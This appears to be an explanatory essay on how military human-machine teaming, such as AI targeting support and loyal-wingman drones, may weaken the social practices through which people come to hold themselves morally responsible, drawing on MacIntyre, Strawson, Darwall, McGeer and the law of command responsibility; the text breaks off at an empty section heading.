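# How human-machine teaming affects the social conditions for human moral responsibility

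## What are human-machine teaming and moral responsibility?

In human-machine teaming, people and an artificial system work on the same task over time, each contributing to the decision or the action. A radiologist who reads scans with diagnostic software works this way, and so does a fighter pilot who directs a drone. A person is morally responsible for an action when others can fairly praise or blame her for it. Teaming raises questions about moral responsibility whenever someone acts on a machine's advice and another person is harmed. These questions are especially hard in war because, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out, military decisions are often about life and death, time is tight, and soldiers may have little chance to look for outside information or help.

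Most writing on the subject is about whom to blame when a human-machine team does wrong. A less familiar worry is about the people in the team, who learned to see themselves as responsible partly because others questioned them, relied on them and held them to account. If a machine that can do none of this takes over much of the advising, they may stop learning from others to see themselves that way.

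### What counts as a team

Armed forces use the word "team" loosely. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) describe a "deep definitional crisis" in *What, Why and When*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The British Ministry of Defence, for example, refers to the "effective integration" of humans, artificial intelligence and robotics into warfighting systems. The study applies this wording to a common situation in recent wars, in which an operator flies a drone, image-recognition software identifies a target, and the operator drops a charge on it or passes its position to the artillery. This situation fits the British wording, although the software cannot recognise the operator's intentions and cannot take over or hand back any part of the job. The study favours a stricter definition, under which team members depend on each other, communicate in both directions, change roles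 as the task changes and share an understanding of the situation. It concludes that the technology of early 2024 could not yet produce a machine teammate that met this definition.

Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) use a less demanding definition in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, a paper on legal liability. They treat two-way communication as the defining feature of teaming. The machine displays sensor data or the likely effect of a weapon, and the person responds with commands to track or attack. A human-factors specialist interviewed by Rickli and colleagues doubted that human teams were a sensible standard for machines, and some experts would stop calling machines teammates altogether.

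The broad sense of teaming is more useful for questions of responsibility, because a person can rely heavily on a machine that nobody would call a colleague. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* also takes the broad view, arguing that hardly anyone can use an advanced system without some training and some sense of its limits. Its model is a team of a human and an animal. The comparison is useful here because a handler cannot wholly predict the animal's behaviour, yet nobody holds the animal responsible.

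Rickli and colleagues arrange the military cases along a line from tool to teammate. Near the tool end they put Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme whose algorithms flagged objects of interest in surveillance footage. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the present system, built by the company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. One Pentagon official told a conference that its users had risen from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Another credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That averages roughly one target every four minutes, which indicates the volume of decisions but not how long anyone spent on a given target, since many people work in parallel. Newer tools aim to be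 faster still. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one that relies on software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own.

Rickli and colleagues place the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, further towards the teammate end. In early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter took control of such an aircraft, the YFQ-44A, for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot issued high-level tactical directives and the drone's own software carried them out, in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In its June 2026 announcement of the production contracts, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the U.S. Air Force calls this pairing "human-machine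 teaming" and foresees about 1,000 such aircraft in all, with more than 150 by the end of the decade. By September it was planning for at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). *Conscientious Centaurs* notes that most of the literature and most concepts for future operations assume a human-machine team, and few planners expect robots to fight by themselves.

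### In, on and off the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, explains the three standard terms for the human's place in it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person authorises it; the person may examine a particular target or choose from a list. With a human on the loop, the system detects targets and fires on them by itself, and the supervisor may have only a limited time to veto. With a human off the loop, nobody supervises the system while it operates.

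These terms describe individual functions better than whole machines. Software flew the YFQ-44A through its manoeuvres, but when the U.S. Air Force fired a missile from one at a digital target in July 2026, it stressed that it had kept human oversight of weapon release. "Oversight" could mean that a human had to approve the release or only that a human could veto it, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who later wants to know what the human did.

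An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system instead informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Bode notes that decision-support systems do quite different jobs. Some describe a situation by collecting and presenting data from many sensors, others predict what will happen by finding patterns in past data, and others prescribe a course of action.

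The distinction between recommending and deciding is less clear in practice than on paper. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, usually wait for an operator's approval, but Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that need no approval in the last stage of flight. And when people almost always accept a system's recommendations, those recommendations begin to function like decisions, regardless of what official rules on human judgment require.

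Bode draws the stronger conclusion that agency in these settings is "distributed", meaning that the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction between person and machine and belongs to neither alone. This seems right as a description of how decisions are made, but it would be a mistake to infer that responsibility is distributed in the same way, because the software helps produce the decision but can't be held to account for it.

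### What "calculative" means

A calculative system computes classifications, rankings, predictions or recommendations, and bears no consequences for them. In *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Peter Layton argues that the computing matters because it favours whatever people can measure. He argues that commanders who rely on decision support come to treat decisions as more of a science than an art, and that quantities displace qualitative judgment. Software can model losses of men and equipment much more easily than what would surprise or panic an enemy commander. Layton therefore expects staffs who use such software to drift towards wars of attrition. He wonders whether this happened in Ukraine in 2023, but says the link can't be proved.

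Language models make the contrast less clear, because "calculative" can no longer mean "deals only in numbers". A model trained on text can produce prose about surprise and morale, and it can produce reasons for its recommendations when a commander asks for them. But it still produces those reasons by computation, and they may not be what led to the recommendation.

The other part of the definition still holds. A staff officer who persuades a commander to order a wrongful strike may have to face an inquiry, the commander's anger and a guilty conscience. A model that did the same would face nothing comparable. Its developers can retrain or withdraw it, but they would be repairing a product, and the model has no career or reputation to lose.

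### Four kinds of responsibility

Walker-Munro and Assaad describe a hypothetical case that shows how many things "responsible" can mean. The pilot of an attack aircraft works with uncrewed sensor drones. The drones classify a convoy's vehicles as legitimate military targets, and the pilot attacks. An investigation later finds that the convoy carried fleeing refugees and that the drones had misread their sensor data.

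Anything that contributed to an outcome is causally responsible for it. The pilot and the drones both contributed, and a scratched lens might have too. Causal responsibility by itself implies no blame, so ascribing it to a machine raises no philosophical difficulty.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The pilot must check targets as far as circumstances allow, the commander must give lawful orders, and the engineers must test their software. Refugees may die even if everyone fulfils these duties, and people can neglect them without anyone getting hurt.

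Legal responsibility is responsibility that a court can assign to someone. Walker-Munro and Assaad distinguish civil liability, which usually leads to compensation, from criminal liability, which for a natural person usually leads to prison. The law may make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if nobody in the firm behaved badly, so legal responsibility can exist without moral fault.

Moral responsibility concerns whether it is fair to blame the pilot, and for what. It also concerns what a person ought to do next. Accountability is closely related. It means owing particular people an account of what one did, with consequences if the account is inadequate. The pilot might be free of moral blame and still owe an explanation to her commander, and arguably to the survivors.

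### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions for fair blame that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, which normally includes some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to choose. The first and third are often combined, leaving two conditions, control and knowledge. The person must have been able to act otherwise in a way that would have made a difference, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what the act might lead to.

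The pilot meets the control condition, since she could have held her fire. It is less clear whether she meets the knowledge condition. If nothing in the cockpit contradicted the drones' information, she may have had no way to find out who was in the vehicles. If she ignored a warning, her ignorance was her own fault and does little to excuse her.

Decision-support systems tend to produce this pattern, in which the person keeps control but knows less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a civilian example, in which judges in several US states used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. The judges had full power over the sentence, but they didn't fully understand how the software calculated the scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

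A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Such a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned in use, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict it. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for machines "over which they could not have sufficient control" (quoted in Walker-Munro and Assaad). Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose for itself, the commander did not choose this target, and the machine cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a just war requires that someone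 can justly be held responsible for the deaths. One objection is that a commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon is responsible for that choice.

A responsibility gap, in which no one is at fault for a harm, differs from the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contributed that it is hard to say who was responsible for what. In the 1980s, for example, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The case involved software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the analysts who studied it found it hard to blame any single person. But people were at fault, and a thorough enough inquiry could in principle determine each person's share.

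### Two questions about responsibility

The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands both concern the familiar question of who is to blame for a given harm. People can ask this about a single strike after it happens, and an institution can settle it by decree. For example, a defence ministry could rule that the officer who approves a strike answers for it, whatever the software recommended, so that every strike has a responsible officer.

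A second open question is whether that officer can continue to see himself as responsible. He may come to experience the approval as a formality. His superiors know how the list of targets came about, so they may stop asking him why he chose as he did, and he may stop preparing an answer. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) calls this temptation "moral insulation". Leaders can experience killing as "technically authorized rather than personally owned" when layers of computation, confidence scores and procedural checks separate them from it. This mechanism is plausible, but whether it operates, and how strongly, still needs to be measured.

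People can also feel responsible for something without being blameworthy. A drone operator, for example, may torment herself for years over a death for which nobody could fairly blame her.

The second question is about more than feelings, because understanding oneself as responsible includes expecting questions about one's conduct and believing one has to answer them. If the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre is right that people can sustain this understanding only among others who actually ask such questions, then a machine's effect on conversations among the people who use it matters a good deal. That effect need not be harmful. Officers who let software draw up a target list may lose nothing if they still argue over the list and expect to explain themselves to one another the next morning.

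## Why would responsibility depend on relations with other people?

The most detailed argument that responsibility depends on relations with other people starts with an invented railway official. *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency* (MacIntyre, 1999) calls him J, for the German *jemand*, "somebody". J lived in a society with unusually well-defined roles. He was a father, the treasurer of his sports club and, in wartime, a non-commissioned officer. He then made his career on the railways, where he scheduled passenger and freight trains, monitored the drivers and dealt with breakdowns.

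Early on, J was mildly curious about what his trains carried. His superiors firmly told him to take no interest in such things and to attend to his job. He got into the habit of not noticing, and he still had it when the trains were carrying munitions and taking Jews to extermination camps. When people questioned him later, he said he hadn't known and had done his duty: "It was not for someone in my position to know." MacIntyre assumes that J was sincere.

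Most people would reject this defence at once. MacIntyre does too, but he thinks rejecting it commits us to more than we notice. On the usual view, people are responsible for what they do intentionally, for features of their actions that they should have known about, and for at least some of the predictable effects. Yet a role can sometimes excuse a person from considering certain things. An examiner who gives the prize to the candidate with the highest marks may know that the winner is arrogant and that the prize will make him worse, but ignoring this is part of the job. A clerk in a lost property office who returns a handgun to an owner he knows is dangerously paranoid has no such excuse. Even if he hadn't known, he might be at fault for not finding out.

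Part of being a moral agent is telling these two cases apart by the best standards available. But everyone around J took the standards of his roles to be the best there were, and he had applied them correctly. Anyone who condemns him is therefore saying that he should have questioned standards that nobody he knew questioned. MacIntyre accepts this, and holds people responsible for the standards they reason from as well as for what they do. The rest of the lecture is about whether a society can leave its members unable to meet this demanding requirement.

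### Three preconditions

MacIntyre argues that a person can exercise the powers of a moral agent only if she understands herself as someone whom others can justifiably hold responsible. How people understand themselves depends partly on the society they live in. He identifies three preconditions, each of which involves other people.

A moral agent must first have a sense of herself as more than her roles. She brings qualities of mind and character to all of them, and being a good scheduler is different from being a good human being. MacIntyre thinks this sense of herself consists partly in how others acknowledge her. They judge her honesty or courage as well as her performance at work, and she responds to them as individuals too.

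She also needs justified confidence in her own judgment. Suppose she thinks, "Nearly everyone agrees that someone in my position should do this, but I judge that I should not." She may be right, or she may be going beyond the evidence, swayed by her dislike of a colleague, or sentimental about suffering. She has grounds for trusting herself only if co-workers, friends and family have criticised her arguments at length. MacIntyre grants that these people may be unreliable too.

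The last precondition is accountability as a person. MacIntyre thinks the notion of responsibility would be largely empty if nobody had to account for failures. J had to account for his failures in each of his roles, but nobody expected him to account for the standards of those roles. A moral agent must also account for her standards to the people she has deliberated with, who can ask how her reasons stood up to the best criticism so far. If she departs from established standards, she also owes an account to those who still rely on them.

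MacIntyre looks for this in certain families, workplaces, schools, churches and local communities, where people question a standard when they are expected to act on it. Official permission to criticise may not be enough. He notes that modern societies have approved roles, such as the "Angry Young Person", whose protests follow a routine and threaten nothing. The same could be true of a review board that always approves what it reviews.

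J's story also shows that the thesis can't be that more accountability always makes people more responsible. His society made its expectations clear and punished failure with severe disapproval, which taught him not to look. He needed to be answerable to people who might ask about anything, including the limits of his job. Armies define roles at least as sharply as J's railway did, so it matters a good deal which questions soldiers can ask each other.

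### Compartmentalisation

J's society had one set of standards for everyone, but MacIntyre thinks modern societies have many and keep them apart. In the 1970s he had a minor part in a study of decision-making in the American electric power industry. The researchers noticed that executives answered substantially the same question somewhat differently depending on whether they thought they were answering as executives, as parents and heads of households, or as concerned citizens. The executives seemed quite unaware of this. As executives, they could not even consider reducing overall power consumption as a serious policy, though they could as consumers or citizens.

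MacIntyre calls this compartmentalisation. Every society has different roles, but in a compartmentalised one each area of life has its own norms, and considerations that matter in one area no longer matter in another. People meet most of their acquaintances in only one area, so they come to respond to the executive or the lawyer rather than to the person. They also have no setting where they can step back together and judge each area's norms with any practical effect.

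One of his examples is the death of a child in a car accident. The family regards it as a loss that nothing can make up for. To the car company's executives, it is part of an annual death rate that they accept in return for the benefits of selling cars. To the family's lawyers, it has a value they can calculate from recent jury awards. Someone who went from the graveside to the boardroom and then to the law firm could adopt each attitude in turn without noticing that they conflict. People also discourage each other from bringing the attitudes of one setting into another. If a power company executive proposed at a policy meeting that customers should use less electricity, the others might treat it as a joke. If she persisted, they would stop treating her as a participant.

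People who live like this lack two virtues that MacIntyre considers essential to moral agency. One is integrity, which he understands as having the same character in every setting. The other is constancy, which means pursuing the same goods over long periods.

The power-company finding is weak support for such a broad diagnosis. MacIntyre calls it an incidental discovery and a mild example. People may have good reasons to weigh things differently in different roles, as the examiner does. The finding, as he describes it, also does not show that the executives had no friends or colleagues who could have pointed out the discrepancy. It illustrates what compartmentalisation would look like, but does not show how common it is.

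### Why the divided self shares the blame

MacIntyre argues against the plea that people have diminished responsibility if society has divided them in this way, though he takes it seriously. He says that what seems to be missing in such people is better described as "active refusals and denials".

He first considers how people move between roles. Someone who is tender with his children at breakfast and ruthless in a meeting at ten is doing something difficult, and both he and others may admire his adaptability. But this skill belongs to neither role, so there must be a person who manages the change.

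People also have to decide how to fill a role. A machine can replace a ticket-seller, but the ticket-seller had choices that the machine doesn't have, such as whether to be cheerful or sullen, careful or careless. Anyone who asks how best to do a job is close to asking what "best" means and whether to keep doing the job this way. Practical reasoning therefore tends to extend beyond the role. It takes self-discipline to keep it within the role every time, and although other people may supply the motive, nobody acquires that habit without cooperating.

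Maintaining contradictions takes the same kind of effort. A person with incompatible attitudes to truthfulness, for example, has to learn to avoid thinking of them together. MacIntyre concludes that such people help to create their own divided state, along with others. Their ignorance and lack of control are often real, but they helped to cause both, and in return they get to lead "blamelessly compliant lives". J's position is even worse, because he could at least judge his way of life as a whole, and he proudly judged it to be the best. He is therefore guilty even if he did not know, and MacIntyre adds that a whole social order shares the guilt.

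If people need others to question their thinking before they can exercise moral agency, and J never had such company, it is hard to see how he could have refused to ask a question, since refusing seems to require that he could have asked it. MacIntyre's conclusion holds only if the deprivation is partial, so that social structures inhibit a capacity people have anyway, and people start avoiding questions while they can still ask them. J's early curiosity about his freight fits this reading. The charge of refusing to ask would be weaker against someone who grew up without ever having been curious.

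MacIntyre concludes from the case that people should always ask what their own social order needs them and others not to know. For someone who works with a decision-support system, "the system didn't show me that" can therefore be true and still fail as an excuse, if she and her colleagues had settled into an arrangement in which nobody would show it to them.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

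MacIntyre assumes that people hold each other responsible and asks what they need to do it well. P. F. Strawson had earlier tried to describe what holding someone responsible consists of, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He wanted to reconcile two sides in a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes settle everything people do. One side defended blame by pointing to its good effects on behaviour. The other replied that nobody really deserves blame unless determinism is false. Strawson thought both sides overlooked what ordinary dealings between people are like.

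If someone steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt. But the contempt will make you feel a kind of resentment that the accident won't. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes". People have these attitudes in response to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show them, and the attitudes rest on a demand for some degree of regard.

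Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" change how we see the injury, but we can still demand regard from the person who caused it. "He's only a child" changes how we see the person, and we tend to stop making that demand. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. We can fight or even negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel or reason with him.

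The pilot who attacked a convoy of refugees because her drones had misclassified it would plead that she "didn't know". If her comrades accepted this plea, they would still be treating her as a responsible person. They would be taking the objective attitude if they instead regarded her as a faulty component and just scheduled more training. Strawson noticed that people can take this attitude towards normal adults too, as a matter of policy or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement", though he thought nobody could keep it up for long.

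Strawson also distinguished attitudes people have on behalf of others, such as indignation, from attitudes they have towards themselves, such as guilt, a sense of obligation and feeling responsible. He thought all these attitudes go together in people, and could hardly imagine anyone in whom one kind was fully developed without a trace of the rest, unless it was "a moral idiot or a saint". He expects readers to recognise this and gives no other evidence for it. If he is right, people who stopped making demands on each other would probably come to feel less bound themselves.

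Strawson held that our commitment to ordinary personal relationships is too deep for any theory to dislodge, which counts against the worry that machines will dislodge it. But a change in how people work may change whom they spend time with, whereas accepting a theory does not. Holroyd, in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, also doubts that our emotional responses are as fixed as Strawson's view requires. She adds that even if they were, this would explain why people hold each other responsible but would not justify the practice.

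### The standing to demand an answer

Resentment involves a demand, which raises the question of what entitles a person to make it. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by making him see that you are in pain, perhaps just by whimpering. If he sympathises, he will regard your pain as a bad thing that anyone who can stop it has reason to stop. Or you could demand that he move. He then has to recognise your authority to make the demand, and if he does, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him "second-personal", because it depends on one person's authority to address a claim to another.

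Darwall then describes a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet. The man treats the rule against doing so as the weightiest reason there could be, but he denies that he is answerable to anyone, even God, for following it. In Darwall's view, this man does not respect other people as persons. He also can't consistently think himself morally obligated, because a moral obligation is something others have the authority to demand of us.

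Like the man with the perfect record, a targeting team could follow every rule while none of its members believed they owed anyone an explanation. Its record would look the same as that of a team whose members did believe this, at least until it faced a situation the rules didn't cover. An inquiry that only checked compliance would miss the change in what members believed.

On Darwall's account, the authority behind a demand can come from different sources. Moral obligations rest on the equal authority of all members of the moral community, while obligations within a military chain of command rest on the authority to issue orders. A person can also make a moral demand of herself, from a point of view she shares with everyone else, so no one else needs to be present. A review of Darwall's book *The Second Person Standpoint* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that duelling in a culture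 of honour seems to have the same structure. Gentlemen made claims on one another, but someone who doesn't care about being ungentlemanly is making no mistake. The duel, like J's railway, shows that people can be thoroughly answerable to each other for the wrong things.

### Responsibility as a skill

Strawson and Darwall describe what people do when they hold one another responsible. Victoria McGeer argues that this practice also makes people fit to take part in it. *Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer, 2018) begins by distinguishing a skill from a mere disposition, such as the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because of its structure and stays fragile without upkeep. A skill develops through practice and feedback, comes in degrees, and weakens when a person stops using it, as a language spoken well in childhood can.

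The source of feedback depends on the skill. A target shooter can learn a lot from where the shots land, but a speaker needs feedback from other speakers, because they share the rules of the language and keep changing them. McGeer thinks responding to moral reasons is more like speaking, because people work out together how they ought to treat one another and have to keep adjusting as circumstances change.

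On McGeer's account, resentment and indignation are a large part of the feedback. Suppose you blame a colleague who has no excuse. Your blame calls for an answer. If all goes well, she recognises that she overlooked a reason, regrets it and undertakes to do better. You forgive her, which makes her more confident that she can. Or she may be indignant and tell you that she did nothing wrong. You then have to argue about what the reasons were, and at least one of you may come to understand them better. McGeer calls these attitudes "proleptic", meaning that they help to bring about the ability that they presuppose. To begin with, a person only needs to be susceptible to such treatment. *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson 2019) defines responsible agency in much the same way, as a susceptibility to developing and maintaining moral agency through being held responsible.

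Manuel Vargas agrees that people need the practice, but he puts more emphasis on their surroundings. As Holroyd explains, Vargas justifies the system of praise and blame as a whole by its tendency to make people more sensitive to moral considerations. Since that sensitivity varies with the situation, a person can be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another. One of his examples is stereotype threat, in which activating a stereotype puts people under stress and impairs their performance. In his later *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility*, Vargas says these practices work partly through costly signals about who is fit for cooperation. Under some conditions this mechanism breaks down, and the practices then lose their usual normative force. So a change in people's relations might weaken the case for blaming them, in addition to any effect on their abilities.

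McGeer and Philip Pettit stress that other people can also extend what a person is able to notice. They compare this to an immune system, which can fight diseases it has already encountered and can also become sensitive to new ones. Someone who cares what an audience will think of her may notice reasons she would have missed alone. Holroyd points out that the account does not specify which audience counts. If it consists only of people she realistically expects to face, and they are uncritical, it will not help her. If it also includes critics she only imagines, she may have some help even when her colleagues have stopped asking questions.

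Holroyd tests the two theories on the case of Alfred, who draws up an all-white, all-male job shortlist because of biases he is unaware of. Vargas's view implies that Alfred is not currently a responsible agent in this respect, because too few people know about such biases or how to counter them. On McGeer's view, he may well be one, because he could learn from reproach. Holroyd sides with McGeer and cites some experiments. In one, confronting people about bias reduced their later expressions of it. In another, blame reduced implicit bias no more than a neutral conversation did, but the people who were blamed expressed stronger intentions to change. In a third, people who were told that bias is common, but not that it is wrong, later showed more of it.

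These results give McGeer some support because they suggest that reproach can make people more attentive. However, the study of blame found a change in intentions but not in the bias itself. The results also concern only one kind of failing, and they provide little evidence on whether the capacity fades without upkeep. To show that it does, researchers would have to follow people who used to receive criticism and no longer do.

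Power may also affect who can criticise whom. In their 2018 collection *Social Dimensions of Moral Responsibility*, Hutchison, Mackenzie and Oshana criticise recent theories for picturing exchanges between people of equal power. McGeer's indignant colleague improves matters by answering back. A junior colleague who can't safely answer back will still learn something from blame, but she may learn only what her superior wants.

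### The view that responsibility lies in the agent

The main rivals to these accounts place responsibility in the individual. *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, presents the best-known version. Roughly, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process in her that responds to reasons. This depends on how the same process would have worked if the reasons had been different, so she can be responsible even if she responded badly this time.

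An officer who approves a strike on a building is responsible for the approval if, had there been clear signs that the building was a school, the way she was deciding would have led her to notice them and at least sometimes to hold back. She is not responsible if she would have pressed the button whatever was on the screen, for example because of a compulsion. Her relations with friends and superiors are not part of this test. Holroyd notes that Vargas rejects the assumption behind it, that the capacity to notice such signs and respond to them belongs to the agent and does not consist in any relation.

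There are good reasons to think that responsibility depends on a person's own capacities rather than on relations with other people. A castaway alone on an island is still responsible for what he does. Lone dissenters sometimes see what everybody around them has missed, and it would be odd to call them less responsible because nobody supported them. This view also explains why blame can be fair. McGeer quotes R. Jay Wallace, who argues that we may hold people responsible if they can grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour accordingly.

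McGeer thinks such theories have trouble explaining blame for failures. Suppose someone had the capacity to respond to a reason and didn't. If chance got in the way, blaming her seems unfair. If she was lazy, we can ask whether she had the capacity to overcome her laziness, and the same problem arises. McGeer responds by reading "you could have done otherwise" as an exhortation to someone who can still learn. On this reading, people deserve blame in the sense that they deserve the feedback they need to develop. That may not satisfy someone who resents an injury, since resentment seems to be about what was done and not only about the wrongdoer's education. McGeer concedes that this is not the austere notion of desert her opponents wanted.

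Both camps accept that people become responsible through others. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind an action be the agent's own, and she makes it her own partly by coming to see herself as a fair target of reactive attitudes. Children learn this from adults who treat them that way. The camps disagree about whether an adult who has learned it still needs others to stay responsible.

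### Three claims about relations and responsibility

The claim that responsibility depends on relations could mean that relations constitute it, that they cause and sustain the capacity for it, or that they only help us know who has it. McGeer's classification of Strawson's followers shows how these differ.

Those she calls Conventionalists hold that a responsible agent is whoever the accepted norms treat as one. Responsibility is then like fashion, where one person can be wrong about whether white knee-socks are fashionable, but the people who set the fashion can't all be wrong. If an army stopped treating the officers who approve strikes as responsible, those officers would no longer be responsible, and the army would not be mistaken. This is hard to believe, because courts in some periods put animals on trial, and we think they were wrong to treat animals as responsible.

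Darwall's theory also makes relations part of what responsibility is, but it implies that responsibility would survive a change in people's habits. Being responsible to someone means that this person has the authority to make a claim, and people can have this authority without using it. The survivors of a strike still have a claim to an explanation even if nobody in the army asks for one. Changed habits would make that claim easier to ignore.

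On what McGeer calls the Indicative View, relations with other people only reveal who is responsible. Similarly, we pick out red things by how they look, but what makes them red is there whether or not we are looking. The view suits theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. On this view, people who stopped questioning each other would be exactly as responsible as before, but their colleagues would be worse at telling who had thought about a decision. Better records or more searching interviews could make up for that loss.

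The claim that relations sustain the capacity gives the most reason for concern, and it is also the one that evidence could most easily refute. It predicts a gradual loss, which might not show for years in those who learned their judgment around demanding people. Newcomers who never had such company would be worse off from the start. Renewed practice should restore much of what was lost, as it does with a language, but better records would do little. MacIntyre mostly holds this view. He says that a person without the right relationships would be left with "a seriously diminished type of agency", but not that she would have none.

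How much a person would lose by working among people who ask few questions also depends on her life outside work. An officer may have a spouse, old friends and perhaps a priest who can ask her what she has been doing and why. If their questions affect how she thinks at work, she can probably do without some of her colleagues' questions. But if MacIntyre is right about compartmentalisation, those conversations won't affect how she thinks at work, and only the people she works with will be able to make her reconsider a target.

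## How does a chain of command make soldiers responsible?

In an army, rank largely determines who may question whom. A captain can ask a lieutenant to explain what her platoon did, and a colonel can ask the captain why he sent it. Armies relied on this arrangement to make somebody answer for each use of force long before they used software to find targets. The arrangement often failed, so it would be a mistake to compare human-machine teams with an ideal army in which everyone asked the right questions.

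### What an order passes on

An order gives its recipient a new duty without ending the commander's. Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant to search a village. The lieutenant now answers for how her platoon behaves there. The captain still answers for deciding on the search, for choosing her to lead it and for what he told her about the villagers. If the platoon shoots a farmer, each officer must account for their own part in it.

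In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler gives the general rule that "responsibility follows authority". He illustrates a commander's responsibility with a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. The US Navy will hold her responsible and relieve her of command. Filler says the Navy removes captains who have not built a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision, though it does not punish captains for every failure.

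The sleeping captain may still be morally blameless, since officers are sometimes careless even under a careful captain. But the navy assigns her role responsibility in advance. She knew when she took command that people would come to her for an explanation, which gave her a strong reason to find out which officers she could trust with the watch.

Commanders also make decisions that their subordinates cannot judge. Kevin Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* gives the example of General Curtis LeMay, whose bombers burned Japanese cities in the Second World War. A bomber crew could hardly weigh the destruction of a city against the aims of the war, but LeMay could. Robert McNamara, who helped plan the campaign, later said that he and LeMay had behaved as war criminals. Schieman has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the bombardiers, but that may only show how readily people excuse low-ranking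 soldiers. Schieman himself gives soldiers the narrower duty of telling combatants from civilians, and a bombardier who drops incendiaries on a residential district can see that he is not fulfilling it.

How much a subordinate has to answer for depends on how much the order left open. Under mission command, a commander explains her goal, her reasons and the limits, and lets her subordinates decide how to achieve it. As Schieman notes, soldiers who lose contact with her can still act sensibly, because they know the outcome she wants and the risks she will accept. The commander has to give her reasons beforehand, and a lieutenant who chose his own method has to give his afterwards. But if she is vague and he shells a school, both have an excuse, because she can say she never ordered it and he can say he thought she wanted it.

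### What the law requires of commanders

Commanders are guilty of the crimes they order, and command responsibility also covers crimes they did not order. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops from committing atrocities in Manila and elsewhere in the Philippines. Schieman explains that the precedent matters because it makes commanders liable for what they should have known, not only for what they knew.

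Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, has a more precise rule. Superiors are liable for failing to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress a subordinate's breach if they knew that he was committing it or was going to, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude this. This wording may not cover a commander who had no such information because she never asked for it.

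The United States has not ratified the protocol, and its military criminal code has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders on this basis. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* is stricter, in Schieman's reading, and makes training and education part of a commander's duties. Much of command responsibility is routine work like this. Officers train and counsel soldiers, look after their health and record how they perform. Each of these tasks gives officers a chance to notice that a soldier should not be carrying a weapon.

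### When a soldier must refuse

Being under command doesn't remove a subordinate's responsibility. Ingierd and Syse (2005) argue in *Responsibility and Culpability in War* that even low-ranking soldiers must in many cases accept moral responsibility for what they do. But the law puts them in an awkward position. The jurist A. V. Dicey remarked that a court martial may have a soldier shot for disobeying an order, and a judge and jury may have him hanged for obeying it.

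Courts require soldiers to refuse orders that are "manifestly unlawful", which lets soldiers trust most orders without checking whether each one is legal. The best-known statement of this test comes from an Israeli military court, after border policemen shot Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The court wrote that the unlawfulness of such an order should fly above it "like a black flag".

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (2023), a lecture from 1964, Hannah Arendt objects that this test only works where criminal orders are exceptions. In the last years of the Nazi regime they were normal. To Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, the clearly unlawful orders were Himmler's of autumn 1944 to stop the deportations. Someone in his position would have had to recognise that the deportations were criminal with no help from the law or the people around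 him. The judges assumed that centuries of moral habit could not suddenly disappear. Arendt doubted that, and the case of J, the railway official who never asked about his freight, gives some reason to agree with her.

The duty to refuse an unlawful order also depends on what the soldier can see. If staff several levels up have mistaken a family's house for a command post, the order to bomb it will look lawful to the pilot. The duty to refuse, which helps against openly criminal orders, therefore does very little about ordinary orders based on bad information.

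### Who asks the questions

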